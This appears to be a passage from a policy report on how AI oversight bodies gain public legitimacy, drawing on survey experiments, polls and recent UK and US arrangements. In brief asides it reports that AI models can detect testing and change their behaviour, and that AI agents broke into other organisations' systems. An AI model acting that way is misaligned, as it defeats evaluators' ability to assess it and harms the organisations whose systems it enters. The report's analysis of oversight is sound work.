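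Distrust of government does not seem to stop people wanting regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor political ideology predicted whether someone thought AI needed regulating. People who saw AI as risky or knew more about it were more likely to think it did. *AI Governance*, from the American non-profit Fathom, describes a public that wants guardrails but has little confidence in either government or industry to provide them. Many people will therefore support creating an oversight body while doubting the people who run it.

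### Whether anyone has heard of these bodies

No published survey seems to have measured how many people have heard of the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, or Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. Pollsters have often measured awareness of AI itself. In July 2026, eight in ten Spanish adults had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Fundación BBVA (2026). In the United States, 47% of adults had heard "a lot" about AI in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Awareness of the bodies that test or regulate AI is very probably much lower, especially as governments keep renaming them.

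Some polls name an oversight body but measure approval of a description of it. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked Americans whether Congress should put the US AI Safety Institute into law, so that it would remain in place whichever party held the White House. The result was 56% in favour, 12% against and 32% unsure. This is weak evidence of diffuse support, even though most respondents wanted to keep the institute through changes of government, because they were approving of a description they had just read. It said the institute's mission was to maximise AI's benefits while reducing harm to national security, public safety and individual rights. Many respondents may not have heard of the institute before.

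Even after that flattering introduction, nearly a third had no view. In the same poll, 38% were unsure about a bill that would have made the institute permanent and given it new functions, and 39% were unsure about a foundation to raise money for its parent agency. Only 20% couldn't choose between mandatory safeguards and no regulation. People found it easier to say they wanted rules than to say what should happen to a particular institution.

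The same caution applies to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), in which 74% of Britons supported giving the UK's institute the powers of a regulator. ControlAI, which campaigns for that change, ran the poll with the polling company YouGov. Someone who had never heard of the institute could like the idea, so the result shows support for a stronger regulator more than loyalty to this organisation.

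### Demand without loyalty

High public demand for oversight makes it easier for politicians to set up an oversight body and give it powers, but it protects the body much less when it makes an unpopular decision. A person can sincerely tell Gallup that safety rules matter more than speed and still be furious when a regulator withdraws the model she uses at work. She accepted slower AI development for society in general, not the loss of a tool she uses herself. The US Supreme Court could rely on long-standing public loyalty when it made unpopular decisions, but a new body has not had time to build it.

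Without that loyalty, people have to judge the decision by whatever else they know, which may include whether they liked the model, whether they trust the government, and what politicians and the companies are telling them. This puts the oversight body at a disadvantage in Britain and the United States, where trust in government to regulate AI is low. A company whose product millions of people use every day will also often be better known than the body restricting it, so the body may have to explain what it is before it can explain its decision.

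The large number of undecided people is a better sign, since they have not rejected any particular body. The body also starts with support from both main American parties. In June 2026, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferred a required government review of advanced models to a voluntary one. Support from both parties is valuable because a long run of defeats for one party badly harmed the Supreme Court. This support may not last, because a single prominent decision could divide the parties over a body that few voters had thought about. The parties were already further apart on the actual AI Safety Institute in January 2025, when 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans favoured making it permanent.

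General demand for oversight also protects the work more than the organisation that does it. A politician who proposed to end all government testing of AI would be going against a large majority, but renaming the testing body, replacing its director or moving its work to another office would probably meet little public resistance, because few people would know what had changed. This may partly explain why the American center could lose its leaders and stop publishing its findings while public demand for regulation was rising.

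## Choosing who decides and how independent they are

Anyone designing an AI oversight body has to choose who makes its decisions and who can overrule or dismiss them, and the public doesn't agree on whom to trust. There are three main options:

- Insulated experts decide, and politicians can't punish them for an unwelcome finding.
- Officials decide and answer to elected leaders, who appoint them, can replace them and may review their proposals.
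- An outside overseer checks somebody else's decisions, as a civilian review board checks a police department or an auditor checks a company.

A body can combine these options. The EU's AI Office, for example, belongs to a political executive but can act on an alert from independent scientists. Researchers have tested public reactions to all three, though mostly with agencies unrelated to AI.

### How much credit experts earn

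*Legitimizing Agencies* (Feinstein, 2024) compared insulated experts with public participation and presidential control. Its experiments involved 9,078 Americans, half of whom had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and half for Joe Biden. Each person read about one new rule: a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ban on most loans with annual interest above 36%, a Department of Transportation limit of ten hours' work a day for truckers, or an Environmental Protection Agency rule letting power plants emit 10% more air pollution to make energy cheaper.

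Some people read only about the rule and how agencies generally write rules. Others read a version that emphasised one of three things:

- In the expertise version, the agency hired staff for their training and not for their political views. Political appointees couldn't punish them for disagreeing. These staff wrote the rule and a technical report explaining it.
- In the participation version, the agency invited public comments, spent months considering them and published a reply.
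- In the presidential version, the president chose the agency's head and could fire that person at any time. The president called for the rule in a speech, and the White House approved it.

Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, using their own idea of what "legitimate" meant. The table shows how much each version changed the average rating.

| Rule | General information only | Expertise | Participation | Presidential control |
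|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on loan interest | 5.44 | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Limit on truckers' hours | 5.57 | +0.19 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Looser pollution limits | 3.42 | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.16 |

Only expertise produced a statistically significant gain for every agency. Participation produced no significant gain for any single agency, and when Feinstein combined the three agencies, it showed a small benefit in some analyses but not others. The only significant effect of presidential control was the loss for the loan rule.

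The gains from expertise were small, between a ninth and a seventh of a standard deviation. The rule itself mattered roughly ten times as much, with the pollution rule scoring about two points below the other two. The gap is probably because most Americans want stricter limits on power plants, although the rules differed in other ways too.

Even so, expertise raised legitimacy ratings as much for the unpopular pollution rule as for the popular ones, without increasing support for the rules. An oversight body needs this kind of effect after a contested decision. Some participants evidently thought an agency had the right to make a decision they disliked, but they were probably a minority, because ratings of legitimacy and support for the rule were very closely correlated (0.83).

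The experiment can't show which part of the expertise version worked. People may have valued the staff's skill, their protection from politicians or the published reasons. This matters for AI because a safety institute can have excellent staff who lack protection from politicians or aren't allowed to publish their reasons.

### What happens when the experts leave

To check whether people noticed the differences between the versions, Feinstein also had a separate group read about the truckers' rule and rate how far the agency had used its expertise, involved the public or followed the president. The participation and presidential versions moved the relevant ratings by more than three points on a seven-point scale. The expertise version moved its rating by only 0.3, probably because people already assume a regulator employs experts. If so, an agency gains little by advertising its experts but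 could lose a good deal if they leave.

Rogowski (2020), in *The Administrative Presidency and Public Trust in Bureaucracy*, ran survey experiments with a national sample of Americans and found that a loss of expertise reduced confidence in several agencies. The effect was strongest among independents and weakest among Republicans. Changes in an agency's capacity or ideological make-up had no detectable effect. An AI oversight body might therefore lose more public confidence from a well-publicised departure of its scientists than from a budget cut. Expertise may also protect a body's reputation after a visible failure, which is a further reason to keep those scientists.

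People also care where experts come from. In two survey experiments with 2,546 Finns in early 2025, involving university researchers often made policy proposals seem more legitimate, though the size of the effect depended on the issue and on whether people liked the proposal. Proposals involving think tanks seemed no more legitimate than those from the government alone, perhaps because many Finnish think tanks have visible ties to parties or interest groups. Many of the people best qualified to test advanced AI models will have worked for the companies that build them, so an oversight body that relies on them should expect questions about their independence.

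### The democratic objection

Nobody elects these experts. If voters dislike what an insulated regulator does, they can't remove the people responsible, and the politicians they can remove may truthfully say they didn't make the decision. Feinstein traces this objection through American legal thought. The law professor Owen Fiss argued in 1983 that elected officials draw their legitimacy from responding to the popular will, and that bureaucracy interferes with this. Chief Justice John Roberts has written that a chain of command from the president makes an agency's power legitimate.

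The objection is strong in the case of AI. A chemist can measure how often a model gives novices useful help with a dangerous substance, but knowing chemistry doesn't give them a special right to decide how much of that danger the public should tolerate in exchange for a useful product.

One reply is that political control doesn't give the public the sense of accountability its defenders promise. Feinstein (2025), in *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, tested this in experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some read about an agency whose decision-makers the president could appoint or remove at will, or whose proposed rules the president could review. They were no more likely to consider the agency accountable to people like them than those who read about a politically insulated agency.

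The earlier experiments suggest why. Trump voters rated the rules on truckers' hours and pollution as more legitimate, by 0.55 and 0.63 points, when they learned that Trump had influenced them. But they rated the truckers' rule 0.42 points less legitimate when they learned that Biden had influenced it, and Biden voters rated the loan rule 0.38 points less legitimate when they learned that Trump had. A body under a president's close control therefore gains some legitimacy among that president's supporters and loses some among opponents, and the two groups switch when the other party wins the presidency. Such control is a poor way to build diffuse support, which has to survive changes of government.

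These results answer the claim that people *feel* better represented when politicians are in charge, but not the moral claim, because a public can be content with rulers it cannot remove. Dividing the decision is a better answer to the moral claim. Elected politicians can define in law which risks are unacceptable and amend the law if voters object. Experts can then judge whether a particular model exceeds the limit, and no politician can alter their finding.

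This division is hard to maintain. Legal limits are often vague and tests uncertain, so experts will still make some value judgments. Publishing the limit and the evidence separately at least lets people see whether they disagree with the law or with how the experts applied it.

### Whom the experts should answer to

An experiment in China gives a reason not to leave oversight to experts alone. Researchers asked 978 people to imagine a government using AI to help make social welfare decisions, and varied who had to explain those decisions and who could demand the explanation. Participants considered it more legitimate for those responsible to answer to citizens than to experts or political leaders, though the researchers had expected them to prefer experts.

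This contradicts the American results less than it first appears to, because Feinstein asked about who makes decisions, while the Chinese researchers asked about who holds the decision-makers to account. Someone can want a trained surgeon to operate and still want patients on the panel that investigates complaints. The Chinese experiment concerned a government's own use of AI, in a country with very different politics, so it is only indirect evidence about regulating developers. Still, it suggests that an expert body would be unwise to answer only to other experts. Various forms of public participation could meet the demand for a public role in accountability while leaving technical judgement to the experts.

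The same participants thought it more legitimate for the officials who operated the system to explain its decisions than for the developers who built it to do so. The public may therefore see an explanation of why a model was withdrawn as less legitimate if it comes from the company rather than the regulator.

### When an outside overseer disagrees

An outside overseer seems to avoid the choice between experts and politicians, because it checks the decision without making it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, tested how such oversight affects public trust. In August 2024 they surveyed 2,503 American adults about a fictional Officer Jones, who swore at someone, used a taser or fired a gun while trying to serve an arrest warrant.

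All participants read that the police chief had investigated and found Jones's conduct either appropriate or inappropriate. A third of them read nothing more. The rest also read that a civilian review board, made up of people from outside the police, had investigated independently and either agreed or disagreed with the chief. Participants then rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the investigation, and how much they trusted the chief and the board to make fair decisions in future.

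On average, the board's involvement did not make the investigation seem fairer, but it did reassure people who strongly disliked the police. The table shows how trust in each institution changed, with the nearest equivalent for an AI safety institute. The chief's figures are relative to cases where the chief decided alone, and the board's are relative to cases where the chief and the board agreed.

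| Police case | AI equivalent | Trust in the chief | Trust in the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief clears the officer, board agrees | Developer calls a model safe, institute agrees | +0.12, not significant | Comparison point |
| Chief clears the officer, board finds misconduct | Developer calls a model safe, institute finds a danger | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Chief finds misconduct, board agrees | Developer reports a danger, institute agrees | No significant change | Comparison point |
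| Chief finds misconduct, board clears the officer | Developer reports a danger, institute finds none | −0.41 | −0.38 |

Disagreement between the chief and the civilian board harmed both institutions, while agreement hardly helped either. People also tended to side with whichever institution reached the finding they preferred. When only the board found misconduct, 69% of Democrats agreed with the board and 61% of Republicans agreed with the chief. When only the chief found misconduct, most Democrats agreed with the chief and most Republicans with the board. Few people seem to have had a settled view about which institution is the better judge.

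Schiff and colleagues conclude that review boards are a net liability if their main purpose is to make the police seem more legitimate, though boards may do other valuable work. That qualification matters more for AI, because a safety institute does not exist to make people trust developers. If a company wrongly calls its model safe, people should trust the company less once the institute finds the danger. The damage to the board itself is more worrying for an institute, though it was much smaller when the board was stricter than the police chief than when it was more lenient. An institute that finds a danger the developer missed would probably lose less trust than one that dismisses a danger the developer admitted.

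The parallel has limits. Most people have firm opinions about the police, but fewer do about model testing, and the parties are further apart on policing than on AI regulation. Participants could also judge for themselves whether an officer should have fired a gun, whereas hardly anyone can check a finding that a model can help with a cyberattack. People might therefore defer more readily to whichever tester seems independent.

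A favourable report from an AI safety institute may also reassure more people than one from a police review board did. Half the participants rated their feelings towards the police at 65 or higher out of 100, so many needed little reassurance. People trust technology executives much less, so more of them may need it. This assumes that outside checking mainly reassures people who distrust the organisation under review.

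Trust in the chief was 0.42 points higher when he found misconduct than when he found none, although nearly all of this gain came from Democrats. This suggests that a developer may earn more trust by publicly reporting a serious flaw in its own model than by presenting an outside endorsement.

The most important difference is that the fictional board could investigate for itself. Rost argues that all oversight depends on this ability, and that the ability is weakening because recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A safety institute also needs the developer to let it test the model.

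### A British institute with experts but no statute

Ministers created the UK's AI Security Institute without an act of Parliament and renamed it in 2025. It describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so it isn't insulated in the way Feinstein's participants read about. It combines the first two options, with expert staff working under ministers who could merge it, rename it again or close it without a new law.

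*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits those experts with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Safety organisations around the world use the institute's testing software. But the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. That request from a foreign government was enough to interrupt the institute's most important work for 17 days, until access returned.

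Kanishka Narayan (2026), Britain's minister for AI, explained in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate that could enforce them. The inspectorate in Narayan's comparison began with four inspectors, while the institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no equivalent law to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government was planning changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents.

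A cross-party committee of MPs pressed for more the following month. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Four of them bear directly on who decides:

- No law gives the state access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' claims about safety.
- Companies have no general duty to report incidents.
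- No authority has the power to stop a dangerous model from being deployed.

The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. This is the same situation as that of the disagreeing review board, except that the company may also carry on anyway. Schiff and colleagues warn that an overseer can lose trust if its findings seem to have no effect, though they didn't test this.

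A statute could give the institute a right of access, protect its staff from reprisals and require it to publish its findings unless there was a specific security reason not to. But as the committee notes, most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but would find it much harder to demand an unreleased model from a laboratory in California.

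It is less clear that the institute should also have the power to ban models. A body that both tests and bans could act quickly on its findings, and the public seems to like the idea of a stronger institute. But companies may share less with a body that can punish them, and every unpopular ban would risk the testers' reputation for neutrality. The committee's own principle is that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This favours leaving the institute to test and publish, and giving the power to restrict models to a minister or a separate regulator, acting under a law that defines the unacceptable risks.

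If separated, the regulator and the institute would sometimes disagree in public, and the review board experiment suggests that people would then trust both less. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving them different questions to answer. If the institute reports only how dangerous a model is, and the regulator decides only whether the law permits that much danger, the regulator could allow a risky model without contradicting the institute's finding.

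Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to help build a British industry of private testing firms by setting technical requirements, while the national accreditation service certifies the firms that meet them. They also think the institute should depend less on early access to models, since it can no longer take that access for granted. Their plan would spread the work among more testers, but it raises the question of who chooses and pays them.

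### American auditors whom the companies choose

The United States has begun to rely on outside overseers for AI. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

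The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of their models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
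| End of December 2026 | Say when they will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the commitments with dates covers publishing their findings.

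These auditors will be outsiders, but each company will choose its own. This is a weak way to win public trust, because the review board experiment shows that an overseer's agreement does little for the organisation under review, while its disagreement hurts it. A company therefore has good reason to hire an auditor who is unlikely to embarrass it, or to keep any disagreement private. Since the public knows this, even an honest favourable audit will persuade fewer people than it should.

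An auditor paid by the company it audits is only loosely the kind of independent expert that Navigator's respondents most trusted to regulate AI. Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, and a public authority supervises the auditors. The AI accord has neither safeguard so far. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and found that voluntary commitments by leading developers had the weakest institutional design.

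The White House's role doesn't make up for this. The director of national intelligence, a presidential appointee, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. Some of Trump's supporters may think better of the accord because he signed it, but Feinstein's results suggest that his involvement would not improve other voters' opinion of it and could make some of them more suspicious. The next president could also drop the accord, because it is voluntary and no law requires it to continue.

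The companies could make their auditors more credible without waiting for legislation. They could let a public body, such as the government's testing center, choose each auditor from an approved list, fix the auditor's term in advance so that it couldn't lose its contract over an unwelcome report, and agree to publish the conclusions. The center would be an imperfect choice because it depends on the White House, but companies would no longer choose their own auditors.

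## Choosing how to consult, explain and disclose

An AI oversight body also has to choose whom to consult before it acts, what reasons to give afterwards and how much of its evidence to publish. Consultation takes months, and publishing some kinds of evidence could help attackers. Researchers know a fair amount about how the public reacts to consultation, less about explanations and very little about secrecy, the area where AI oversight differs most from the work of older agencies.

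### Five ways to consult

American agencies write most of their rules by a procedure called notice-and-comment. The agency publishes a proposal, lets anyone comment on it, considers the comments and replies to the significant ones. Wealthy and well-organised groups often dominate the process. Feinstein and Walters, in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, tested public reactions to this ordinary procedure and to four others that might produce a fairer mix of voices:

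- With balanced comment, the agency seeks out groups that have an interest but might not respond, and waits until it has heard from a varied set of people.
- A public advocate is an agency official who represents the general public and submits a separate comment on its behalf.
- In stakeholder deliberation, people from the affected groups meet before a proposal exists, review the evidence with a mediator and try to agree on one.
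- A citizen panel does similar work, but its members are ordinary people, whom the agency usually picks at random so that they resemble the public.

In the first study, 4,050 Americans read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Some read only that the agency would write the change and publish its decision. The others also read about one of the five procedures or a combination. Everyone then rated the agency on eight seven-point scales covering legitimacy, fairness, trustworthiness and similar qualities.

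In the second study, 1,800 people chose between two procedures at a time, which also differed in how long they would delay the decision, from 4 to 102 months. The table combines the results of both studies. The last column shows roughly how long a process with each form of consultation could take before people liked it no better than a four-month process without that consultation.

| Procedure | Gain in the agency's average rating | Gain in how often people chose it | Delay that cancels the gain |
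|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comment | 0.15 | 13 points | About 51 months |
| Balanced comment | 0.46 | 21 points | About 102 months or more |
| Public advocate | 0.34 | 6 points | Just under 25 months |
| Stakeholder deliberation | 0.46 | 21 points | Between 51 and 102 months |
| Citizen panel | 0.34 | 8 points | About 25 months |

People chose a process 8 percentage points more often if a citizen panel drafted the proposal than if the agency's own staff did. But they chose a process about 7 points less often if it took 25 months instead of four, which nearly cancels the gain from using a panel. Delays of up to 18 months made almost no difference. Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers throughout.

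Ordinary comment produced the smallest gain in the first study, and that gain could be due to chance. In Feinstein's earlier experiments, where public participation meant ordinary comment, it also added little or nothing. Stakeholder deliberation followed by ordinary comment rated highest, gaining 0.63 points, about half a standard deviation. However, people who read about that combination were also told that the agency considered the comments carefully and replied in writing. The description of ordinary comment alone left this out, so part of the extra gain may come from the reply.

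Citizen panels did about as much as any other procedure to make the agency seem more responsive to "people like you", but on their own they didn't measurably improve opinions of how legitimate its decision-making was. Perhaps people like the idea of a panel but doubt that its members can judge whether a 74-year-old should fly an airliner. They might have the same doubt about a panel on AI and cyberattacks. In the Facebook study, too, people rated expert panels above juries of ordinary users.

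These acceptable delays may be too long for decisions about AI models. The question of when pilots should retire will be much the same in four years, but an AI model may have been released and withdrawn by then. A regulator can avoid this problem by consulting on its standing rules instead of on each model. For example, it could spend a year hearing views on how much help a model may give with a dangerous chemical, then apply the resulting limit to a new model within days. The drawback is that most people who later lose a model they rely on will have missed the consultation because they didn't know it would matter to them.

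Neither study told participants what the agency decided about the pilots, and nobody had lost anything when they rated it. The gains therefore show how consultation affects opinions of an agency before a contested decision, but not how much of that goodwill remains afterwards.

### Who takes part

*Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) did include a decision. Beyers and Arras showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 heads of food, packaging and hospitality businesses a newspaper article about a fictitious proposal to require organic packaging for all food. According to the article, the rule would be costly for companies and might raise prices. Its five versions described different consultations, and the table shows how acceptable people found each procedure on a scale from 0 to 1.

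| Consultation | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Open online consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The mixed committee scored highest with citizens and company leaders, although among company leaders its lead over open consultation could be due to chance. Beyers and Arras had expected open consultation to win because anyone can take part. One advantage of a committee is that the agency can say exactly who sat on it. Belgians are also used to governments that negotiate with organised groups, so the result might be weaker in Britain or the United States.

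Citizens thought a committee of business groups was no better than no consultation at all. The public is therefore unlikely to count the European Commission's technical dialogues with developers as consultation, even where they are the quickest way to get a dangerous model fixed. For its general rules, the AI Office would do better to consult developers together with consumer groups, trade unions and the smaller businesses that depend on the models.

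None of the consultations changed how acceptable people found the packaging rule itself. One hopeful sign is that right-leaning citizens, who generally disliked the rule, accepted it much more readily if they approved of the procedure. Among people with the lowest opinion of the procedure, predicted acceptance fell from 0.72 on the far left to 0.36 on the far right. Among those with the highest opinion, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.80. But Beyers and Arras warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people who like a rule tend to think well of the procedure behind it.

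A larger European study reached a more optimistic conclusion. ACES's *Do governance reforms affect public acceptance* (2022) describes how Jonathan Zeitlin and colleagues asked 9,022 adults in six countries (LSE, 2021) which procedures they would support for regulating pesticides, and whether farmers should be allowed to use the weedkiller glyphosate. They then asked whether people would accept the opposite decision if it came from a procedure they supported, and people became more willing to accept it.

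The two studies differ in ways that might explain the results. Most of the Belgians already liked the packaging rule, so a good procedure could change few minds, whereas Zeitlin's team looked specifically at unwelcome decisions. But the team also asked people to imagine a procedure they personally endorsed. No real agency can give every opponent their favourite procedure, and people can easily promise in a survey to respect the result. Zeitlin's study is good evidence that people want their acceptance to depend on procedure, but weaker evidence that it would.

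Participants in a real negotiation may likewise approve of the process and still challenge the result. Some American agencies negotiate the text of a rule with the affected groups before publishing it. Feinstein and Walters cite research by Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein, who argue that taking part makes people see the process as more legitimate whether or not the result favours them. Feinstein and Walters also cite Cary Coglianese, who found that opponents challenged negotiated rules in court about as often as other rules.

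### Refusing to consult

A body may lose more by avoiding a normal procedure than it gains by following one. *Procedural Fairness and the Legitimacy of Agency Rulemaking* (Ruder and Woods, 2020) reports a survey experiment in which openness and public participation made rulemaking seem fairer. But how legitimate people considered an agency depended mainly on whether it avoided such procedures, and also varied between policy areas.

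The two American studies of pilots' retirement fit this finding. In the first, the comparison group read nothing about comments, and ordinary comment barely improved the agency's rating. In the second, participants read that under the alternative the agency "does not accept comments", and they chose ordinary comment far more often. The studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the difference makes sense because most people don't think about comment periods until they hear that an agency has refused to hold one.

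In April 2025, the White House issued a memorandum telling agencies to skip public notice and comment when repealing regulations it considered unlawful. It called the process unnecessary in those cases. Agencies have mostly kept consulting the public, possibly because the law requires it.

An AI regulator will sometimes have a good reason to act before consulting, such as when a model is helping criminals break into hospitals. It can still disclose that it skipped the hearing, explain why, hold one within weeks, and let the restriction lapse unless it gives reasons for renewing it. None of these experiments involved an emergency, so it is only a guess that a late hearing would prevent most of the damage to public acceptance.

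### The case against more procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, thinks American administrative law suffers from a "procedure fetish". As Feinstein and Walters present his argument, lawyers care intensely about procedural regularity and assume that everyone else does too, when the public is "mercifully unaware" of the details. Each extra requirement looks reasonable alone, but together they take so much time and staff that agencies can't do the work legislators gave them. The procedures also fail to restrain powerful interests, which can afford to use them all. The abundance movement, which wants government to make it easier to build housing and clean energy, makes a similar complaint.

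The objection is at least as strong for AI. A large developer can submit thousands of pages to a consultation, ask for more time to respond to everyone else's comments and then challenge the outcome in court. Its model stays on the market throughout. A small institute might assign half its staff to the replies when they could otherwise be testing models.

Feinstein and Walters found that ordinary people value participation when they learn about it, whichever party they support, so lawyers aren't the only ones who care about it. Even after learning about the delays, people often preferred the slower process. Bagley's scepticism therefore looks wrong as a claim about what people say they want, at least for the better forms of consultation.

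The experiments told participants about the procedure, but most people never hear how an agency made its rules. Feinstein and Walters reply that people hurt by a decision will look into how it was made, and will care a great deal if they find that nobody gave them a say. That is probably true of someone who loses an AI model she uses at work. But in the Swedish experiments on unwelcome decisions, procedures had little effect on people like her.

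The study provides even less evidence about the harm caused by delay. Participants read that a decision would take 51 months, but they didn't have to live through the wait. Someone who had spent those four years being defrauded by criminals using an unregulated model might have chosen differently. The case about pilots didn't show anyone being harmed by the delay, and the study never compared support for a slow agency with support for one that acted quickly and prevented harm. Bagley could still be right that slow agencies lose public support, even if he is wrong about what the public prefers in a survey.

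He describes the choice of procedures as an optimisation problem, which seems right. An AI body should probably hold one serious, balanced consultation on each major rule rather than a string of superficial ones, which would cost more and, on this evidence, win less acceptance. A fixed deadline would limit how long any company could drag the process out, and people accepted a delay of up to about 18 months without minding.

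### Giving reasons

Consulting people creates an obligation to answer them. According to Feinstein and Walters, 2025 research by Ine Goovaerts, Jenny de Fine Licht and Sofie Marien found that a government loses perceived legitimacy if it disregards a citizen panel's recommendations, but can regain some of it by giving reasons. A body that isn't prepared either to follow a panel or to answer it in detail may be better off without one.

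This is a particular danger in AI oversight. Suppose a panel recommends allowing a model, and the regulator then receives classified evidence that a hostile government has used the model to plan an attack on a power grid. The regulator would have to overrule the panel without revealing its best reason. It could reduce this risk by asking panels about general limits, such as how much danger is worth accepting for a useful product, rather than about individual models.

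An explanation should also show people what difference they made. In *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012) studied 215 Swedish pupils whose classes again had to choose between giving money to charity and keeping it. The pupils voted in some classes, and the teacher decided in others. Some classes discussed the choice first.

Voting and discussion each made the procedure seem more legitimate than a decision by the teacher alone, although discussion added nothing significant once pupils could vote. Both worked by making pupils feel they had influenced the decision. Pupils' opinion of the decision itself didn't explain the effect. A regulator can't let users vote on whether to withdraw a model, but it can tell them which comments changed the rule. "We considered all submissions" gives nobody a reason to feel they influenced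 the decision. It would be better to say, for example, that the limit on chemistry questions now exempts universities because 40 of them objected, and that the regulator rejected a developer's request for a higher limit because the regulator's own tests contradicted the developer's figures.

People may also take reasons more seriously if somebody can check them. Experiments by the law professor Jed Stiglitz, which Feinstein and Walters describe, found that giving reasons made people more satisfied with a decision and more likely to think it fair and the decision-maker honest. The effect was particularly strong when a court might review the decision. However, his participants had no stake in the outcome, so the results may apply more to the watching public than to the users of a withdrawn model.

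### What openness does to trust

Publishing more information doesn't reliably make an institution more legitimate. In experiments by de Fine Licht and others, which Beyers and Arras review, telling people *how* officials reached a decision often had no effect on whether they accepted the procedure or the decision. Detailed accounts of the process sometimes reduced acceptance, perhaps because people saw bargaining and disagreement that they had not imagined. Explaining *why* officials chose a policy worked better.

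A safety institute that wants to be open might therefore publish a clear statement of what it found and why it matters before it publishes the minutes of its meetings. Minutes still help keep the institute honest, because journalists and members of parliament can use them to catch misconduct, but the institute shouldn't expect them to make it popular.

Openness about bad news has a downside. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, found that candour about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

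For an oversight body, this looks like a conflict between decision acceptance and something closer to diffuse support. Suppose a regulator withdraws a model and admits that two of its five tests found no danger. Some users will take the admission as proof that the withdrawal was a mistake. Others may conclude that the regulator tells the truth even when it is inconvenient, and remember that at the next decision. A regulator that expects to make many disputed decisions should normally make such admissions, even if fewer people accept the first decision as a result. However, the vaccine experiments measured immediate reactions, so they can't show whether the trust lasts long enough to make up for that lost acceptance.

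Official information also has to be understandable. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt key information was missing. They may have been justifying doubts they already had, but they cited incomprehensible information more often than missing information. A 200-page evaluation that is too technical for most of the public to understand can satisfy every demand for transparency and still leave them suspicious.

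### What an AI oversight body cannot publish

Few ministries or courts have as many good reasons for secrecy as an AI oversight body does, and the reasons call for different treatment.

Trade secrets include a model's source code and the way a company trained it. Publishing them could hurt the company and help its competitors, and developers might stop sharing anything with a voluntary testing body. But the public seldom needs these details to judge a decision. A regulator can report that a model failed a test without revealing how its developer built it. The regulator should also make the company justify each claim of secrecy, since companies can use the "trade secret" label to hide embarrassing information.

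Some evidence that a model is dangerous is itself dangerous to publish. If testers get a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent, publishing them as proof would make them available to anyone. Testers can usually publish a measurement instead. For example, the scores Scale AI published from its chemistry test give some idea of the danger without revealing the answers.

Classified findings are the hardest to handle because the intelligence agency that supplied them may not let the oversight body describe them or even confirm that they exist. The body then can't give its real reasons, and a vague reference to national security would sound the same as one from a government protecting a favoured company.

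### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a version of this problem in December 2026, when they issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

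The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

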